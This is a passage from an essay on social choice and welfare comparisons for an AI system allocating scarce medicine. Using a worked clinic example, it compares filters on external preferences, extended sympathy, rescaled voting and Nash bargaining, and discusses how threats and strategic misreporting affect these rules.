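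Chang would exclude Ana's sympathy anyway, because she feels it for Ben and not for Carl. Carl has a good objection to counting it, since nobody would grieve for him and a clinic that counted grief would put patients at a disadvantage for being lonely. Excluding Ana's sympathy still seems harsh because her suffering would be real, but if Ben goes untreated, the town can help her in other ways, such as counselling or time off work, without taking medicine from someone who would benefit more.

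### Love of kin and loyalty to a group

Many people would like a rule that counts Ana's love for her son but ignores a preference for one's own ethnic group. None of the filters discussed so far does this. A ban on malice allows both preferences, while Dworkin's and Chang's filters exclude both. Baker's rule excludes group loyalty that comes from contempt for outsiders but allows it when it comes from affection for one's own group.

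A more promising approach may be to separate people one knows from people one does not. Harsanyi reports that the philosophers Derek Parfit, James Griffin and Tim Scanlon proposed something like this when defining a person's utility. They would count only preferences about conditions that significantly affect the person's own life, such as the well-being of family and close friends, and leave out wishes about remote places or the distant future. Harsanyi called this sensible, although he kept all external preferences out of the social sum.

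By this rule, Ana's love for Ben would count, because her life would change greatly if he died. A man's preference for his own ethnic majority would not, because his life hardly changes when a stranger from that group wins a scholarship. The rule also fits Kolodny's and Scheffler's view that relationships give people reasons for partiality, since two strangers with the same ancestry need not have any relationship.

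But the rule has some awkward results. It would count a sister's wish to move her brother up a waiting list and ignore the teacher's concern for children abroad, although most people would probably admire the teacher more. It would also count an employer's love for his son when the son applies for a job at the firm, which is nepotism. And where ethnic groups live apart, people's friends and relatives mostly belong to their own group, so counting personal ties would bring back some group favouritism.

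A public system may not need such a rule. If everyone received the same amount of love from relatives, counting it would multiply everyone's stakes by the same number and change no decision. For example, if Ben and Carl each had a mother with a care weight of 0.5, Ben's total would be 15 and Carl's 18, so Carl would win, just as he does when the system counts only personal preferences. Counting relatives' love therefore affects the result only when some people receive more of it than others, which is when counting it seems least fair. This argument does not cover what relatives lose in their own lives, such as the support a child gets from a patient's wages, but those losses are personal, so a filter would keep them.

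### Who would apply it

Courts already apply a kind of filter. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the United States Supreme Court held that a state could not take custody of a child away from a divorced mother for marrying a man of another race. The Court said that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but that the law cannot "directly or indirectly, give them effect". The judges only had to rule that prejudice was no reason to take the child away, without measuring anyone's prejudice or subtracting it from a total.

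Measuring would be much harder, as Dworkin's discussion of pornography shows. Some people object to seeing it advertised in the street because they dislike the sight of it, which is a personal preference. Others dislike being reminded of what their neighbours enjoy. Many object for both reasons. A parent's hopes for her children's attitudes to sex are also partly moral opinions. Dworkin thought that better information would not solve this, because our words for motives are too imprecise for an exact filter.

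He considered two ways for a society to deal with mixed motives. It could treat them all as tainted and reject any regulation based on them. Or it could let them count, but not as the only justification for a law that seriously harms the people its supporters condemn. He preferred the second rule, which would let a town confine pornography shops to certain districts but not ban people from reading pornography in private.

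Designers of an AI system could use a similar rule without sorting every motive exactly. They could test each decision with and without the preferences they have doubts about. The motives matter only if the result changes. If it does, and somebody would suffer a serious loss, the system should use the result without the doubtful preferences. Dan's resentment changes the result, so the system should leave it out. Without his resentment, Ana's love also changes the result. If the designers count her love as doubtful too, Carl gets the dose.

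Someone still has to decide which preferences are doubtful. Dworkin believed that a democracy has no way to separate the personal and external parts of the votes it counts, so he wanted individual rights to protect people from the external part. An AI company, by contrast, could ask a model to infer people's motives from what they write, then ignore wishes it judged to be only envy or malice without telling anyone. The company should at least publish its rules and let people challenge how it applies them. Rights are easier to check, because a court can see whether a system has denied a patient treatment without finding out what Dan feels about Ben.

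## Comparing people by imagining oneself in their place

No matter how strict the filter is, the clinic's system needs a common scale to compare Ben's gain with Carl's, and their own choices cannot provide one. One way to get one is for a judge to imagine being each of them and decide whether it would be better to be Ben in one situation or Carl in another. Economists call this *extended sympathy*.

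### Ranking lives as well as outcomes

An ordinary preference is between two outcomes, such as Ben getting the dose and Carl getting it. An extended preference is between two pairs, each made up of a person and a situation. With two patients, there are four pairs: Ben treated, Ben untreated, Carl treated and Carl untreated. To rank them, the judge imagines having each man's health, money and family, and also his tastes. If Carl loves living alone and she would hate it, she has to imagine living alone and loving it. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) quotes a passage in which Harsanyi called this "imaginative empathy".

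Suppose Ben has been ill for years and would still be in some pain after treatment, while Carl's illness is milder. The judge might then rank the four pairs, from worst to best, as Ben untreated, Ben treated, Carl untreated, Carl treated. The gains of 10 and 12 did not tell us that Ben is worse off than Carl whoever gets the dose. If she can also judge how far apart the four lives are, we can give each a level:

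| | If Ben gets the dose | If Carl gets the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's level | 30 | 20 |
| Carl's level | 50 | 62 |
| Total | 80 | 82 |
| Level of whoever is worse off | 30 | 20 |

A system that adds up the levels treats Carl. A system that puts the worst-off person first treats Ben.

The two rules require different information. If we added 40 to both of Ben's levels, his gain would still be 10, so treating Carl would still give the higher total. But Ben would now be better off than Carl, so the worst-off rule would favor treating Carl. If we instead left Ben's levels unchanged and raised Carl's treated level from 62 to 620, the worst-off rule would still favor treating Ben.

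### Arrow's way round his own theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow is famous for a theorem from 1951 that rules out comparisons of this kind from the start. He looked for a rule that would turn people's separate rankings of some options into one group ranking, under four conditions:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people have, and the group ranking is always complete and consistent.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
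3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
4. There is no dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that with two or more people and three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first. Suppose the clinic could also keep the dose in reserve. One voter ranks the options Ben, Carl, reserve; another, Carl, reserve, Ben; and a third, reserve, Ben, Carl. Ben then beats Carl, Carl beats the reserve, and the reserve beats Ben, each by two votes to one.

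Arrow let the rule use only each person's own ranking because he thought that an explanation should rest on differences we can observe. Suzumura (1994) explains in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Extended Sympathy Type and the Possibility of Social Choice* that nobody's choices seemed to reveal whether one person was better off than another. At the clinic, Ben and Carl each want the dose, so if only they count, a rule that treats them alike can only declare a tie.

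He later returned to such comparisons because he wanted a basis for a theory of justice. In a 1978 essay, published in Spanish as *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (Arrow, 2014), he argued that people can have preferences about things they cannot choose. A sick woman prefers to be well whether or not a cure exists. If a cure exists, we can test her preference by offering to sell her the cure, but she had the preference all along. Arrow thought that a preference for being Carl over being Ben could make sense in the same way.

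The philosopher Patrick Suppes had already built a test of justice on such comparisons in 1966. Under this test, one outcome is better than another if we can pair their places so that each place in the first is at least as good as its partner, and at least one is better, no matter who occupies them. The test can't settle the clinic's case, because treating Ben gives places at 50 and 30, while treating Carl gives 62 and 20. Treating Carl gives the better top place, but treating Ben gives the better bottom place.

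Amartya Sen added a requirement in 1970 he called the identity axiom. It requires a judge who imagines being Ben to rank Ben's situations as Ben does. Without it, a judge who distrusted doctors could declare Ben better off untreated even if Ben wanted treatment.

Arrow's essay reports that Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick had each proved a result about rules that can use the order of people's levels of well-being but not the sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose such a rule ignores people's identities, considers only the two options being compared, disregards anyone indifferent between them, and counts any change that helps somebody and hurts nobody as an improvement. The rule must then put the worst-off person first, breaking ties by looking at the next worst off, unless it always puts the best-off person first.

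The clinic example shows why. The levels are 20, 30, 50 and 62, but a rule that uses only their order gives the same result whether Carl would gain 12 or 12,000. It must treat all conflicts alike when one person is worse off than the other whichever option is chosen, so it must either always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off one.

This is close to John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off, except that Rawls measured people's resources and liberties, not their utilities. Arrow was not satisfied with the worst-off rule. He thought a tiny loss to the worst-off person should sometimes be acceptable if it brought large gains to everyone else. He also thought we should save something for future generations even though we expect them to be richer than we are, which the rule seems to forbid. A designer who shares these intuitions needs to compare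 the sizes of people's gains and losses as well as their levels of utility.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi got the gains by adding chance to the exercise. His impartial observer must choose between two societies without knowing who she will be in them, and she has an equal chance of being each person. If only the two patients matter, her expected utilities are

Ben gets the dose: ½ × 30 + ½ × 50 = 40

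Carl gets the dose: ½ × 20 + ½ × 62 = 41

She chooses to treat Carl. Because she has an equal chance of being each person, her expected utility is the average of their utilities, so for a fixed population she always picks the option with the highest total. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem did not determine people's weights, but here the equal chances make them equal.

The result depends on what the levels measure. Suppose they measure how good each life is, and the observer is cautious, so she values a life at the square root of its level. Treating Ben is then worth about 6.27 to her and treating Carl about 6.17, so she chooses Ben. Harsanyi would answer that utilities describe her choices between gambles, so they already include her caution. But this does not answer Sen's objection that such numbers need not measure how well people's lives go. Adler thinks the matter is open to reasonable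 debate and much less settled than Harsanyi realised.

Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, but he expected them to concentrate on the worst place. Arrow asked why they should not concentrate on the best one instead. Rawls answered that they would be averse to risk. Arrow thought this brought Rawls close to the utilitarians, who can also favour the worse off because they usually gain more from the same help.

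One observer gives the system a single scale, but another might give it a different one. Harsanyi thought they would agree, because his *similarity postulate* holds that people's basic reactions to a situation are much the same once we allow for differences in taste, upbringing and so on. If Carl enjoys solitude because of his genes and childhood, the observer should imagine having those too, and any other observer who did so would reach the same ranking. Arrow similarly treated the ability to enjoy wine as a good, along with the wine itself.

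John Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, argued that this does not work, because it confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate this with his example. Olga cares more about intellectual achievement than money, and Neil cares more about money. We can ask both to compare being an academic who loves academic life with being a banker who loves banking, and describe the upbringings that gave the academic and the banker their tastes. Olga may still prefer to be the academic and Neil the banker, because their own upbringings shaped the values they judge by, and adding detail to the lives they are judging does not change those values.

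The philosopher Daniel Hausman had a related objection, according to a forum summary of his *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*. Psychologists may be able to work out which childhoods produce which preferences, but that doesn't show how well off one person is compared with another when each has a given share of what they prefer.

### Whether the observer takes on Ana's love

So far the observer could only turn out to be Ben or Carl. If everyone in the example counts, she might also be Ana or Dan, and then we have to decide how much of them she takes on.

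Harsanyi told the observer to take on each person's cultural values and psychological makeup, which for Ana surely includes loving her son. If Ben gets the dose, the observer gains 5 as Ana and loses 4 as Dan. Averaging over the four people gives the same result as adding up their whole preferences, so the observer treats Carl, but only because of Dan's grudge. She is impartial about who she will be, but she still counts Ben's recovery twice, once as Ben and again as Ana.

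If we told her to leave out the love, she would be imagining a woman who has Ana's house, job and health but does not care whether her son gets well. Few mothers would recognise themselves in that woman. Leaving out the love is harder in Arrow's version, because he counted other people's reactions among a person's circumstances, to the extent that the person cares about them. To leave out Dan's spite, and later all external preferences, Harsanyi had to add a filter to the thought experiment, because imagining oneself in everyone's place does not determine which of their feelings to count.

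Under the worst-off rule, these feelings matter only when they belong to the worst-off person. Suppose Ana's level is 40, or 45 if Ben gets the dose, and Dan's is 60, or 56 if Ben gets it. Neither of them is the worst off, so Ben still gets the dose. But suppose Dan is so miserable that his level is 10 if Carl gets the dose and 6 if Ben does. Dan is now the worst off, and the rule gives the dose to Carl to spare him, even if Ben stood to gain far more than 10. Adding up everyone's levels would at least weigh Dan's grudge against Ben's health, whereas under this rule the grudge settles the matter once Dan is unhappy enough. Anyone who wants to put the worst off first therefore has an especially strong reason to filter out malice.

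Partiality can also enter through the judge. Suppose Ana makes the comparisons, and she puts Ben's untreated level at 10 instead of 20 because he is her son and she cannot bear to think of him ill. The total is still 80 if Ben gets the dose, but it falls to 72 if Carl does, so the dose goes to Ben. Ana has not asked anyone to count her own feelings, but they affect the result through her estimate of Ben's level, so a filter on external preferences would not remove them.

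Arrow saw that the comparison must give the same result whether Ben, Carl or a third person makes it. Adler likewise wants the ranking of a life not to depend on whose life it is. A designer could try to meet this demand by removing the names and asking people from another town, but strangers know less. Ana may have rated Ben's condition as worse because she knows that he hides his pain. A sensible design would let her give evidence about Ben but not decide how his life compares with Carl's.

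Removing the names also removes what matters most to Ana, which is that Ben is her son. Arrow quoted Blaise Pascal's remark that we never love a person, only qualities, and worried that describing people as lists of qualities denies their individuality in some deep sense. If Kolodny is right that a mother loves her son because he is her son, not for his qualities, no list of Ben's qualities will explain why Ana wants him to have the dose. Leaving out her reason may be a good thing when comparing patients, but it means the method cannot measure the claim that partial people make and can only set it aside.

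### Caring about someone instead of becoming them

Adler thinks the trouble starts with asking the judge to become somebody else. One of his objections is that she often couldn't. A woman born in 1980 could not have been born in the first century BC or the sixteenth century AD, so asking whether she would rather be Cleopatra or Shakespeare makes her choose between two impossibilities.

Greaves and Lederman answer this objection convincingly. A deluded man can believe he is the philosopher David Hume without believing anything absurd about how two men could be one. If beliefs about who one is make sense, so do preferences about it. The judge doesn't have to forget who she is either, because people often prefer things they know are not the case.

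Adler's other objection, which he calls the *wrong kind of preference* problem, matters more here. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. Parfit got what he wanted, but his own life is no better for it. A person can therefore have a sincere and well-informed preference that has no bearing on their own welfare.

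The same thing can happen to a judge who imagines other lives. If she believes in punishment, she may prefer being a criminal who goes to prison to being one who escapes, although prison is worse for him. If her own preferences are impartial, she may not mind whether she is the person with $20,000 or the person with $100,000 in the same society, because the society contains the same people with the same incomes either way. So Harsanyi's observer has to be selfish, and her decision is impartial only because he doesn't let her know which person she will be.

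Adler replaces empathy, which means taking up someone's point of view, with sympathy, which means caring about them. To compare two outcomes for Ben, the judge cares only about Ben and asks which outcome she wants for his sake. She does the same for Carl. But she cannot care only about Ben and only about Carl at the same time, so she cannot use sympathy to judge whether Ben or Carl is better off. For that comparison, Adler has her judge their well-being directly.

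Adler's method suits the clinic example rather well. Ana can honestly judge that Carl would gain more from the dose and still want Ben to have it. Her judgment and her wish are hard to separate under Harsanyi's method, because it relies on what she would prefer, whereas Adler's relies on what she believes.

It is less clear how to count Ana's love when the life being assessed is her own. Someone who cared only about Ana would want to spare her grief, but it is disputed whether they would also count Ben's recovery if she never learned of it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, whose account of sympathy Adler uses, holds that his children's happiness after his death will add nothing to his own welfare. Adler suggests that a child's flourishing can benefit a parent who never feels happy about it, and arguably one who never hears of it. A good friend of Dan's might want him to get over his grudge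 rather than have it satisfied. Adler allows this, since a sympathetic person may sometimes disagree with someone about what is good for them.

One might object that Adler's account is circular, because it explains well-being by people's judgements about well-being. He replies that we can similarly explain redness as whatever makes things look red to normal observers, and that this explanation still helps us build a machine that detects red things. Greaves and Lederman object instead that the aim was to base comparisons on preferences alone, and a judgement that Carl is better off is a belief, not a preference. They are right, and this should trouble anyone who insists on using only preferences. A clinic that only needs a fair comparison has less reason to care whether it is based on beliefs or preferences.

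### When the judges disagree

Other judges will disagree, as Olga and Neil do, so the system needs a way to combine many extended rankings into one. Adler considers a *pooling rule*, under which one life is at least as good as another only if every judge thinks so. The clinic could then say that Ben is worse off than Carl only if nobody in town thinks Ben is better off.

Requiring everyone to agree gives each person a veto, as Greaves and Lederman (2016) point out in *Aggregating extended preferences*. If a single person sincerely regards education as a curse, we can no longer say that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical life without education. In a country of any size, someone will disagree in this way about almost any comparison. But Queen Victoria was plainly better off than the average Roman slave, and a theory fails if it doesn't let us say so.

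Greaves and Lederman then show that the problem extends beyond this pooling rule. Their result resembles Arrow's, but it allows the final ranking to leave some lives incomparable. Suppose a method respects unanimous judgements, treats judges alike, and compares two lives using only the judges' rankings of those two. Suppose also that "strictly better off than" is transitive, so that if A is better off than B and B than C, A is better off than C. If the judges could disagree widely enough about some set of lives, then every judge has a veto over every comparison within that set. They call this spinelessness.

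A veto also brings partiality back. Suppose Ana sincerely thinks Carl would be better off without treatment than Ben would be with it, and Carl's friends think the opposite. Neither ranking prevails, no matter how many neutral judges agree with one side, because Ana's disagreement alone blocks the comparison.

Greaves and Lederman consider three responses and recommend dropping the independence condition, since it would be hard to deny that judges could disagree this widely and odd to give up transitivity. The method could then use the judges' whole rankings. They mention the *Kemeny–Young rule*, which picks the overall ranking with the fewest disagreements with the judges' rankings, counted pair by pair. If 99 judges think that Ben is worse off than Carl and one thinks the opposite, siding with the 99 creates one disagreement on that pair, while siding with the dissenter creates 99. The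 rule uses only the order of lives, so a system that needs to compare gains would need a version that uses more information. Adler has studied the parallel problem of combining people's moral rankings.

We can treat judges alike and still give them different amounts of influence over a particular comparison. Greaves and Lederman think it is reasonable for Annie's ranking to count for more when we compare two lives she might have, as long as Ben's ranking also counts for more when we compare his. This would give Ben extra say over how much the medicine would help him. It would not give Ana extra say over Ben's life, let alone Carl's.

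Even with a good way of combining judges' rankings, they doubt that extended preferences can rescue the theory that well-being consists in satisfied preferences. If judges may rank Ben's possible lives differently from Ben, the combined ranking can contradict his preferences about his own life. If judges must respect any facts about who is better off but may disagree about the rest, most lives become incomparable. And if we require fully rational judges to agree on everything, Ben's rational preferences depend on everyone else's, which depend in turn on his.

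Greaves and Lederman suggest two other ways to compare people. One uses the structure of each person's ranking, for instance by scoring everyone's best outcome 1 and worst outcome 0. This is closely related to giving everyone an equal vote budget. The other treats differences in how strongly people want things as facts that need no further explanation.

Neither they nor Broome concludes that comparisons between people are meaningless. They take it as given that some comparisons are true, and count it against a theory if it cannot account for them. A public clinic can also operate when some comparisons have no definite answer. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a mathematical model in which comparisons are only approximate, so some pairs of lives have no definite ranking.

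How much the gaps matter depends on the rule. If each of the four levels could be wrong by up to 4 points, Ben's treated level is at most 34 and Carl's untreated level is at least 46. Ben is then worse off whoever gets the dose, so the worst-off rule still treats him. The totals differ by only 2 points, so much smaller errors could reverse their order. A designer who wants to treat Carl because he would gain more has to trust the judges' estimates far more than one who wants to treat Ben because he is worse off.

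## Summing, equal votes and bargaining compared

Even if the judges agree on a common scale and everyone in town accepts the numbers in the treatment example, the clinic's system still needs an aggregation rule. It could add up everyone's utilities, give everyone the same number of votes, or look for a deal that nobody would refuse. The choice of rule affects who should get the dose, mainly because the rules give different amounts of influence to Ana's love for Ben and Dan's grudge against him.

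### Adding up utilities

Harsanyi's weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for everyone, gives Carl the dose by 12 to 11. This rule's great merit is that it counts how much people have at stake. If Carl stood to gain 1,000, only a very large number of mildly irritated neighbours could outweigh him. The rule also meets Harsanyi's conditions, so it never imposes an outcome when everybody would prefer another. If several systems serve the same people, they should share one set of weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that systems with different weights will miss changes that would benefit everyone, at least when the effects of their choices simply add up.

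The best-known fault of summing is that it favors large, affectionate families, and the advantage grows quickly with family size. If relatives give one another's lives a care weight of 0.5, a family of five counts as much as 15 people without attachments, and a family of ten as much as 55. A designer could correct this by lowering the weights of people who care about many others, which is roughly what an equal vote budget does.

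### Giving everyone the same vote budget

The simplest kind of budget is *range rescaling*, also called the zero-one rule. It sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1, then adds up the scores:

score of x for person i = (Uᵢ(x) − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

When there are only two options, everyone with a preference gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, so the rule is equivalent to majority voting. The family of five now loses to the twenty loners, 5 votes to 20. At the clinic, Ben and Ana vote for Ben while Carl and Dan vote for Carl, so the vote is tied. Without Dan, Ben wins 2 to 1.

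The budget stops a family from gaining extra influence because its members love each other, but it gives Dan more influence. In the plain sum, his grudge counted for 4 units, a third of Carl's stake in the medicine. With the budget, it counts as much as Carl's whole stake, and it still would if Dan's care weight for Ben were only −0.001.

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) discuss a starker case from Pearce. Either four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness, or the four get 1,000 each and the fifth is cured. If we rescale each child's preferences over only these two options, the extra toy wins by 4 votes to 1. We can avoid this by rescaling over every conceivable outcome, including those in which one of the other four children dies. One toy is then a tiny part of each of the four children's ranges, while the cure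 is most of the fifth child's, so the cure wins.

Both versions have a mathematical defence. Peitler and Schlag want a social ranking that obeys expected utility theory, treats people alike, and prefers any change that helps somebody and hurts nobody. No such ranking can satisfy both Arrow's independence condition and an assumption Arrow made without stating it, that the ranking of two options never depends on which other options are available. If we relax this assumption just enough, and there are enough possible options, the only rule left is to add up scores rescaled over the available options. Relaxing independence instead leaves only the rule that adds up scores rescaled over all possible options.

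I think the second, broader version is better for a clinic, because it lets some decisions matter more to a person than others. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, the philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord add that rescaling separately for each decision can lead to circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They admit that the broader version is much harder to use. The clinic would have to know where Ben's treatment falls among all the things that might ever happen to him.

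Broad rescaling gives less weight to people who care about others. If everyone's best and worst possible futures were 100 units apart, dividing by 100 would give the same result as the plain sum, and Carl would win by 0.12 to 0.11. But Ana's range is wider, because her best future includes a good life for Ben and her worst includes a bad one. Dividing by a larger number makes everything she wants count for less, including medicine for herself.

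The five siblings show how large this effect can be. Suppose each sibling's own fortunes can vary by one unit, and their care reaches only one another's personal gains. Primus's range is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and each of the others has a range of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. Dividing by these ranges makes each person's weights, including the weight on their own wants, add up to 1:

| | Weight on own wants | Weight on each sibling's wants |
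|---|---|---|
| Primus | 0.556 | 0.111 |
| Each of the others | 0.714 | 0.071 |

We can now add up how much each person's wants count in total:

Primus: 0.556 + 4 × 0.071 ≈ 0.84

Secundus: 0.714 + 0.111 + 3 × 0.071 ≈ 1.04

In the plain sum, Secundus's wants counted about 7 per cent more than Primus's. Now they count 24 per cent more, because the weight Primus gives to others out of affection reduces the weight on his own wants. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz 2019) describes a common alternative that makes each person's utilities for all the items on offer add up to 1. If the items are one unit of help for each sibling, this gives the same 0.84 for Primus and 1.04 for Secundus.

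The penalty can disappear if the siblings rescale for one decision at a time. Suppose they are deciding only who gets a present worth the same to each of them. Everyone scores himself 1 and all the others 0, so Primus's extra kindness has no effect and all five tie. If they could also give the present to nobody, that would become everyone's worst option, and the 7 per cent penalty would return.

### All-or-nothing preferences

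Range rescaling uses only a person's highest and lowest scores, so it favours people who see every choice as all or nothing, as a parent with a single concern may. Suppose a town must choose among ten hospital plans. Greta cares only about whether a plan includes the ward her son needs, so she scores the five that do 1 and the other five 0. Hana cares about all the patients equally. She scores the best plan 1, the worst 0, four others 0.6 and the remaining four 0.4. When the choice is between two of those eight plans, Greta's scores may differ by 1, while Hana's differ by at most 0.2.

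MacAskill and his colleagues prefer *variance rescaling*, which divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. Greta's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and Hana's about 0.24, so Greta now has 2 at stake in such a choice and Hana 0.83. Greta's influence falls from five times Hana's to about 2.4 times.

MacAskill and colleagues start their argument with someone who finds every option equally good and so has no influence on the result. If we treat a person's scores as a point in space, we can measure the person's say by the distance from that point to the nearest one where all the scores are equal. The standard deviation of the scores measures this distance, so making it the same for everyone gives everyone an equal say. They developed the argument mainly for combining moral theories, but they think it applies to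 people too.

Variance rescaling also penalises Primus, though less than broad range rescaling does. If the siblings' fortunes vary independently and by equal amounts, Secundus's wants count about 11 per cent more than Primus's. Another weakness is that a standard deviation depends on how likely we think each option is. If the planners add twenty near-copies of the plan Hana finds dreadful, her influence over every other choice changes, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The usual answer is to fix one set of probabilities for everybody, but someone then has to choose it. None of this affects the clinic if we rescale for that decision alone, because range and variance rescaling agree when there are two equally likely options, and the vote is still 2 to 2.

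### Bargaining over a lottery

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargaining in 1950. The *disagreement point*, d, is what everyone gets if the talks fail. Among the outcomes that leave nobody worse off than d, Nash's rule picks the one with the highest product of gains:

(U₁(x) − U₁(d)) × (U₂(x) − U₂(d)) × … × (Uₙ(x) − Uₙ(d))

The rule needs no common scale. If we multiply Carl's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times larger and the same outcome wins.

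Nobody can split the dose, but the patients can bargain over a lottery that treats Ben with probability p and Carl otherwise. Suppose that if they fail to agree, nobody gets the dose and everyone's utility is 0. With only Ben and Carl at the table, the product is

10p × 12(1 − p) = 120p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1/2, so they toss a coin. If Ana joins them, her gain is 5p, and the product becomes

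10p × 5p × 12(1 − p) = 600p²(1 − p)

Its slope, 600(2p − 3p²), is zero at p = 2/3, so his mother's love raises Ben's chance to two in three.

The amounts 10, 5 and 12 had no effect on either answer. If k people want Ben treated, m want Carl treated, and none of them would gain anything without a deal, Ben's chance is k/(k + m). The clinic could get the same result by drawing a name at random and letting that person decide. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) proved this in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* for bargaining between two moral theories, whose weights may be unequal. By the same calculation, the family of five would have a one in five chance of rescue. So in a choice between two options, only the number of people on each side matters under bargaining, as it does under equal votes, but the smaller side gets a chance instead of nothing.

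If we add Dan, his gain is −4p, which is below 0 for any p above 0. Nash's rule allows no outcome that leaves anyone worse off than no deal, so p must be 0. The system can still treat Carl, since that helps him and hurts nobody, but Ben has no chance of treatment. Even the slightest grudge would give Dan this veto over Ben's treatment.

The rule is hard on kind people as well. Suppose only Ben and Carl are bargaining, and Ben has a care weight of 0.5 for Carl. Ben then gains 6 when Carl gets the dose, and the product is

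(10p + 6(1 − p)) × 12(1 − p) = 12(6 + 4p)(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 0, so Ben loses his even chance of treatment because he is kind. He is worse off even by his own generous standards, because he gets 6 instead of the 8 he could expect from a coin toss.

Bargaining looks better when people have more than one thing to trade. Suppose the clinic also has one place on a rehabilitation course, worth 12 to Ben and 4 to Carl. If they toss one coin for the dose and another for the course, Ben can expect 5 + 6 = 11 and Carl 6 + 2 = 8. If they bargain over both together, Nash's rule gives Carl the dose and Ben the course, and each gets 12. A system that settles every dispute separately would miss such trades.

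Some evidence suggests that people like the results of Nash's rule. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three proposals that affected three groups of equal size. One proposal would reduce the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two. Another would reduce it by $51 for everyone. The first has a higher sum of savings (203 against 153) but a far lower product (10,201 against 132,651).

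When people saw only numbers and the two rules gave different results, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. When the researchers added charts, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product. This suggests that many people will accept a smaller total to avoid leaving one group with almost nothing. But the word "compromise" may have encouraged them to choose an even division, and the people in these scenarios had no relatives to favor or enemies to disfavor.

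Like the bargain over paperclips and staples, Nash's rule conflicts with expected utility theory, because Ben and Carl's coin toss has a higher product than either certain outcome. Peitler and Schlag count this against bargaining rules. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one form of summing. The later version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open.

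### Threats and the disagreement point

Dan has a veto only because we assumed that no deal means no dose. With the same four people and the same preferences, other disagreement points give very different results:

| What everyone gets if talks fail | Ben's chance of treatment |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets the dose | 0 |
| Each person's own worst outcome | 1/2 |
| The choice of a person drawn at random | 1/2 |
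| Ben gets the dose because he came first | 1 |

In the second row, Dan's worst outcome is −4, so his gain from a deal is 4(1 − p). The product is then proportional to p²(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 1/2. In the third row, Ben already has an even chance, and any change would hurt two of the four. In the last row, Ben and Ana refuse every lottery that could take the dose away from him.

A clinic can choose its disagreement point, but in ordinary bargaining people try to make it worse for their opponents. Suppose only Ben and Carl are bargaining, and Carl threatens to do Ben 5 units of harm if they don't agree. Avoiding the harm now counts as part of Ben's gain, so the product is proportional to

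(10p + 5)(1 − p)

and Ben's chance falls to 1/4. If Carl threatens 10 units of harm, Ben's chance falls to 0. The rule gives the whole dose to Carl because Ben has already "gained" so much by not being hurt.

This is true of other bargaining solutions besides Nash's. The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that several standard solutions calculate people's payoffs by imagining that they split into two hostile camps, each trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's. A designer could deal with Carl's threat by refusing to count threatened harm, but would then have to distinguish hurting people from declining to help them. If Ben owned the dose, his refusal to give it away would also leave Carl worse off than a deal would, but few people would call that a threat.

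### Lying and making friends

These results assume that people report their preferences honestly. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting theirs, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this standard to people who supply comparisons for training language models, and also defines a looser standard that allows a small gain from lying.

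A theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1973 shows how demanding the standard is. Fickinger and colleagues applied it to a robot that learns by watching several people. Suppose the people care little about the demonstrations and much more about what the robot does later. If the robot's method involves no chance, then everyone can have a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if the robot has two possible courses of action or one person decides everything. A straight vote between Ben and Carl is safe from this kind of manipulation, but a vote among ten hospital plans is not.

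Fickinger and colleagues also simulated a person showing a robot what to do in a small grid world. The person liked two features of the grid almost equally. An honest demonstration worked best when a second person wanted one of those features, but a misleading one worked better when the second person wanted something else. People are thus most likely to mislead the system when they disagree, which is also when its choice depends most on what they tell it.

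Under the plain sum, Ana can exaggerate. Economists know they can prevent this by charging people for the losses their reports impose on others. The other three prefer Carl by 12 to 6. If Ana overstates her 5 units and gets Ben the dose, she must pay the difference of 6, which is more than the dose is worth to her, so she has no reason to lie. The method would work at an auction, but at a public clinic it would let rich parents buy medicine that poor parents could not afford.

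Equal budgets limit how much anyone can exaggerate in total. Suppose each extra point for a plan raises its chance of winning by the same amount. Under range rescaling, Hana does best to give 1 to every plan she finds better than average and 0 to the rest, which hides how strongly she feels about each. Under variance rescaling, such extreme scores would raise her standard deviation and shrink everything she reports, so she does best to report her true preferences. But if she knows that only two plans have a real chance, she will put her whole budget on those two.

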